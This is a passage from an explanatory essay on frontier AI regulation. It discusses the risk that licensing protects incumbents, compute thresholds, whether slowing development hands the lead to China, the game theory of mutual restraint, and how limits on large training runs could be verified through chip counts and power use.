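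There is some historical support for the concern that licensing protects established companies from competition. From 1938 to 1978, American airlines needed a federal licence for every route between states. Between 1950 and 1974, the agency in charge received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business and approved none. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation of this kind commonly ends up serving the industry, because a few companies care intensely about each decision while the public barely notices. An added problem with AI is that the officials best qualified to run a licensing system will often have worked for the companies that already hold licences.

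Ferguson's two targets should be judged separately. An agreement among rivals to release better models more slowly is what a cartel would want, whatever its motive, but a pace set by law would apply to everyone and be chosen by lawmakers who answer to voters. The waiver may also be unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist did not think the leading companies needed one to talk about safety, and antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities already let companies share cybersecurity information.

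The usual reply to the objection that licences favour large companies is to limit who needs one. Approval that costs $10 million adds 1% to a $1 billion training run, but a start-up that spends $1 million could not afford it, so the law can exempt the start-up. The liability and shutdown proposals are even easier to restrict to large companies, and a rule that applies only above $500 million in revenue can hardly protect those companies from smaller competitors that don't have to follow it.

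But a rule that is narrow at first may not stay narrow. If chips keep becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost under $20 million in five years, so a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more small firms. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but by then better algorithms would allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than the new threshold. Delay also hurts a challenger with a year's funding far more than a company with a large existing business. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Ferguson described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" in August. That competition makes an immediate monopoly less likely, but a badly designed licence would put it at risk.

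### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not. If American developers paused for six months and Chinese developers carried on, the American lead would shrink by about six months. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is harder to argue now, because Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by only about three months, though the gap may be wider for unreleased models. Reason magazine also blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. The Chinese company DJI now dominates that market, although low manufacturing costs helped it too.

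One reply to the concern that regulation would let rival countries get ahead is that the rules can be narrow. A country gets most of its economic and military benefit from AI by using it widely, and requiring licences for a few frontier models leaves firms and armies free to use everything they already have. This argument is convincing if licensing causes only a modest delay. It is much less convincing if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead at the frontier could then grow into a large one.

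China also regulates its AI industry. Since 2023, its companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. These rules mostly control political content, though, and don't show that China would accept limits on how capable its models become.

Whether both countries could slow down together depends on how much each trusts the other. Suppose each country values joint restraint at 10, restraint while the other races at 0, and racing at 6 whatever the other does. Each should then hold back only if it is more than 60% confident that the other will too, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth 6. With these invented numbers, both countries would prefer joint restraint, but both would race if they were only 50% confident. Inspections that raised their confidence to 70% would lead both to hold back. If racing were worth more than 10 to either country, no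 amount of inspection would persuade that country to hold back.

The United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue in September, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell wants a secure line like the Cold War hotline, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A hotline helps when something has already gone wrong, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump also told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", which gives China little reason to expect American restraint.

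A limit would need verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and went on to build the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Large training runs are easier to detect than germs. The number of chips a run needs is

N = C / (s × u × t)

where C is the training compute, s is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice and t is the length of the run. With chips that manage 10^15 operations a second, used at 40% of their capacity for 90 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips. They would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as a town of over 30,000 American homes, so inspectors could look for the power supply and the chip purchases.

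Export controls on advanced chips also exploit developers' dependence on hardware, and the Sanders-Casar bill would use them against countries that kept building. But smugglers have evaded these controls, and Kornbluh complains that the Commerce Department did not act on one case for a year. Verification will also get harder. If algorithms keep becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, in three years a developer could match today's training run with about 2,000 of the same chips, which a government could hide in an ordinary industrial building.
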